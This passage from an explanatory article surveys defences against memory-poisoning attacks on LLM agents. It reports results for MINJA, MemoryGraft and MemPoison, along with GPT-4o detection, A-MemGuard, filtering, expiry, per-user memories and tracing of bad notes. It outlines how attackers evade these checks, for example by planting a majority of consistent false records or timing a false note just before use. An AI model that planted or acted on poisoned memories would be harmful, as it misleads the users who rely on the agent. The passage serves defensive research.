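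Checks that look for suspicious content are less reliable. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag requests that carried the MINJA attack. Given a precise description of the attack on the medical agent, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on one set of records, but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the medical attacks and 53 of the shopping ones. It also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical requests, so the agent would have lost most of what it could learn from honest users. In *MemPoison*, 27 per cent of answers were still shifted towards the attacker's goal after the memory was cleaned.

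Another defence, A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning in related memories to find any that disagree with the rest. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites reported results in which it stopped over 95 per cent of attacks and slowed the system by about 15 per cent. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker adds enough consistent false records to form a majority. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes it as unsuitable for memories that store plain facts, because it needs lines of reasoning to compare.

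*The Price of Safety* (2026) measured how four defences affect an agent's accuracy when nobody is attacking. None reduced it detectably, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Two of them, cleaning memories and checking their origin, never acted on the harmless data, so the test provides little evidence of how they would affect accuracy when they did act. A third defence filtered memories as the agent retrieved them. It dropped only 2.2 per cent of the memories it judged, but this affected 14.9 per cent of questions. The researchers examined 50 of the removed memories and found that only two removals were justified. The filter may have had little effect on accuracy because the agent could usually answer without the missing memories, and an agent that depended more on its notes might lose more accuracy.

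### Expiry and separate memories

Deleting notes after a fixed time limits how long a false one can do harm, but it also deletes lessons that are rarely needed. If the invoice agent learns from a mistake in December how to handle the year-end accounts, and its notes expire after 90 days, it will make the same mistake next December. Dong and colleagues add that expiry doesn't stop an attacker who plants a false note just before the victim uses the agent.

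Deleting notes according to their value and risk can work better than deleting them by age. When the system in *Forget to Improve* did this, poisoned notes that had passed its first check fell to a fifth of their earlier presence in memory within three rounds, while genuine notes remained.

Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic form of MINJA, much as isolation in processors stops one program from training another's predictions. The attacker would then have to take over the victim's account. But separate memories don't help if the user's own agent reads a malicious document, as in MemoryGraft.

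Separate memories also mean that each user's agent learns only from its own mistakes. If 100 people each ask for a total from the same website, their agents may make the same mistake 100 times, when agents with a shared memory may make it only once. A company could share only notes that a person has approved, as CAITLYN does with its rules. That would keep common lessons available, but somebody would have to read the notes.

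### Removing a bad note after the harm

Notes are easier to remove than lessons in a model's weights if the owner knows which notes are bad. Restoring a week-old copy of the memory removes everything an attacker has added since then, but it also removes that week's legitimate lessons and keeps any bad notes planted earlier.

*MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for finding the notes that caused a harmful action, so the owner can delete them and keep the rest. *MemSecBench* (2026) is a test that tracks a poisoned note from storage to a confirmed harmful result and checks whether the memory can recover.

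Deleting the original note may not be enough. If the invoice agent has followed a false note on ten tasks, it may have written ten more notes that recommend the same shortcut. A record of which notes influenced which, like the one in *MemLineage*, would let the owner find all ten. Some of them may also contain useful lessons from those tasks, so the owner has to either read each one or delete them all and lose those lessons.
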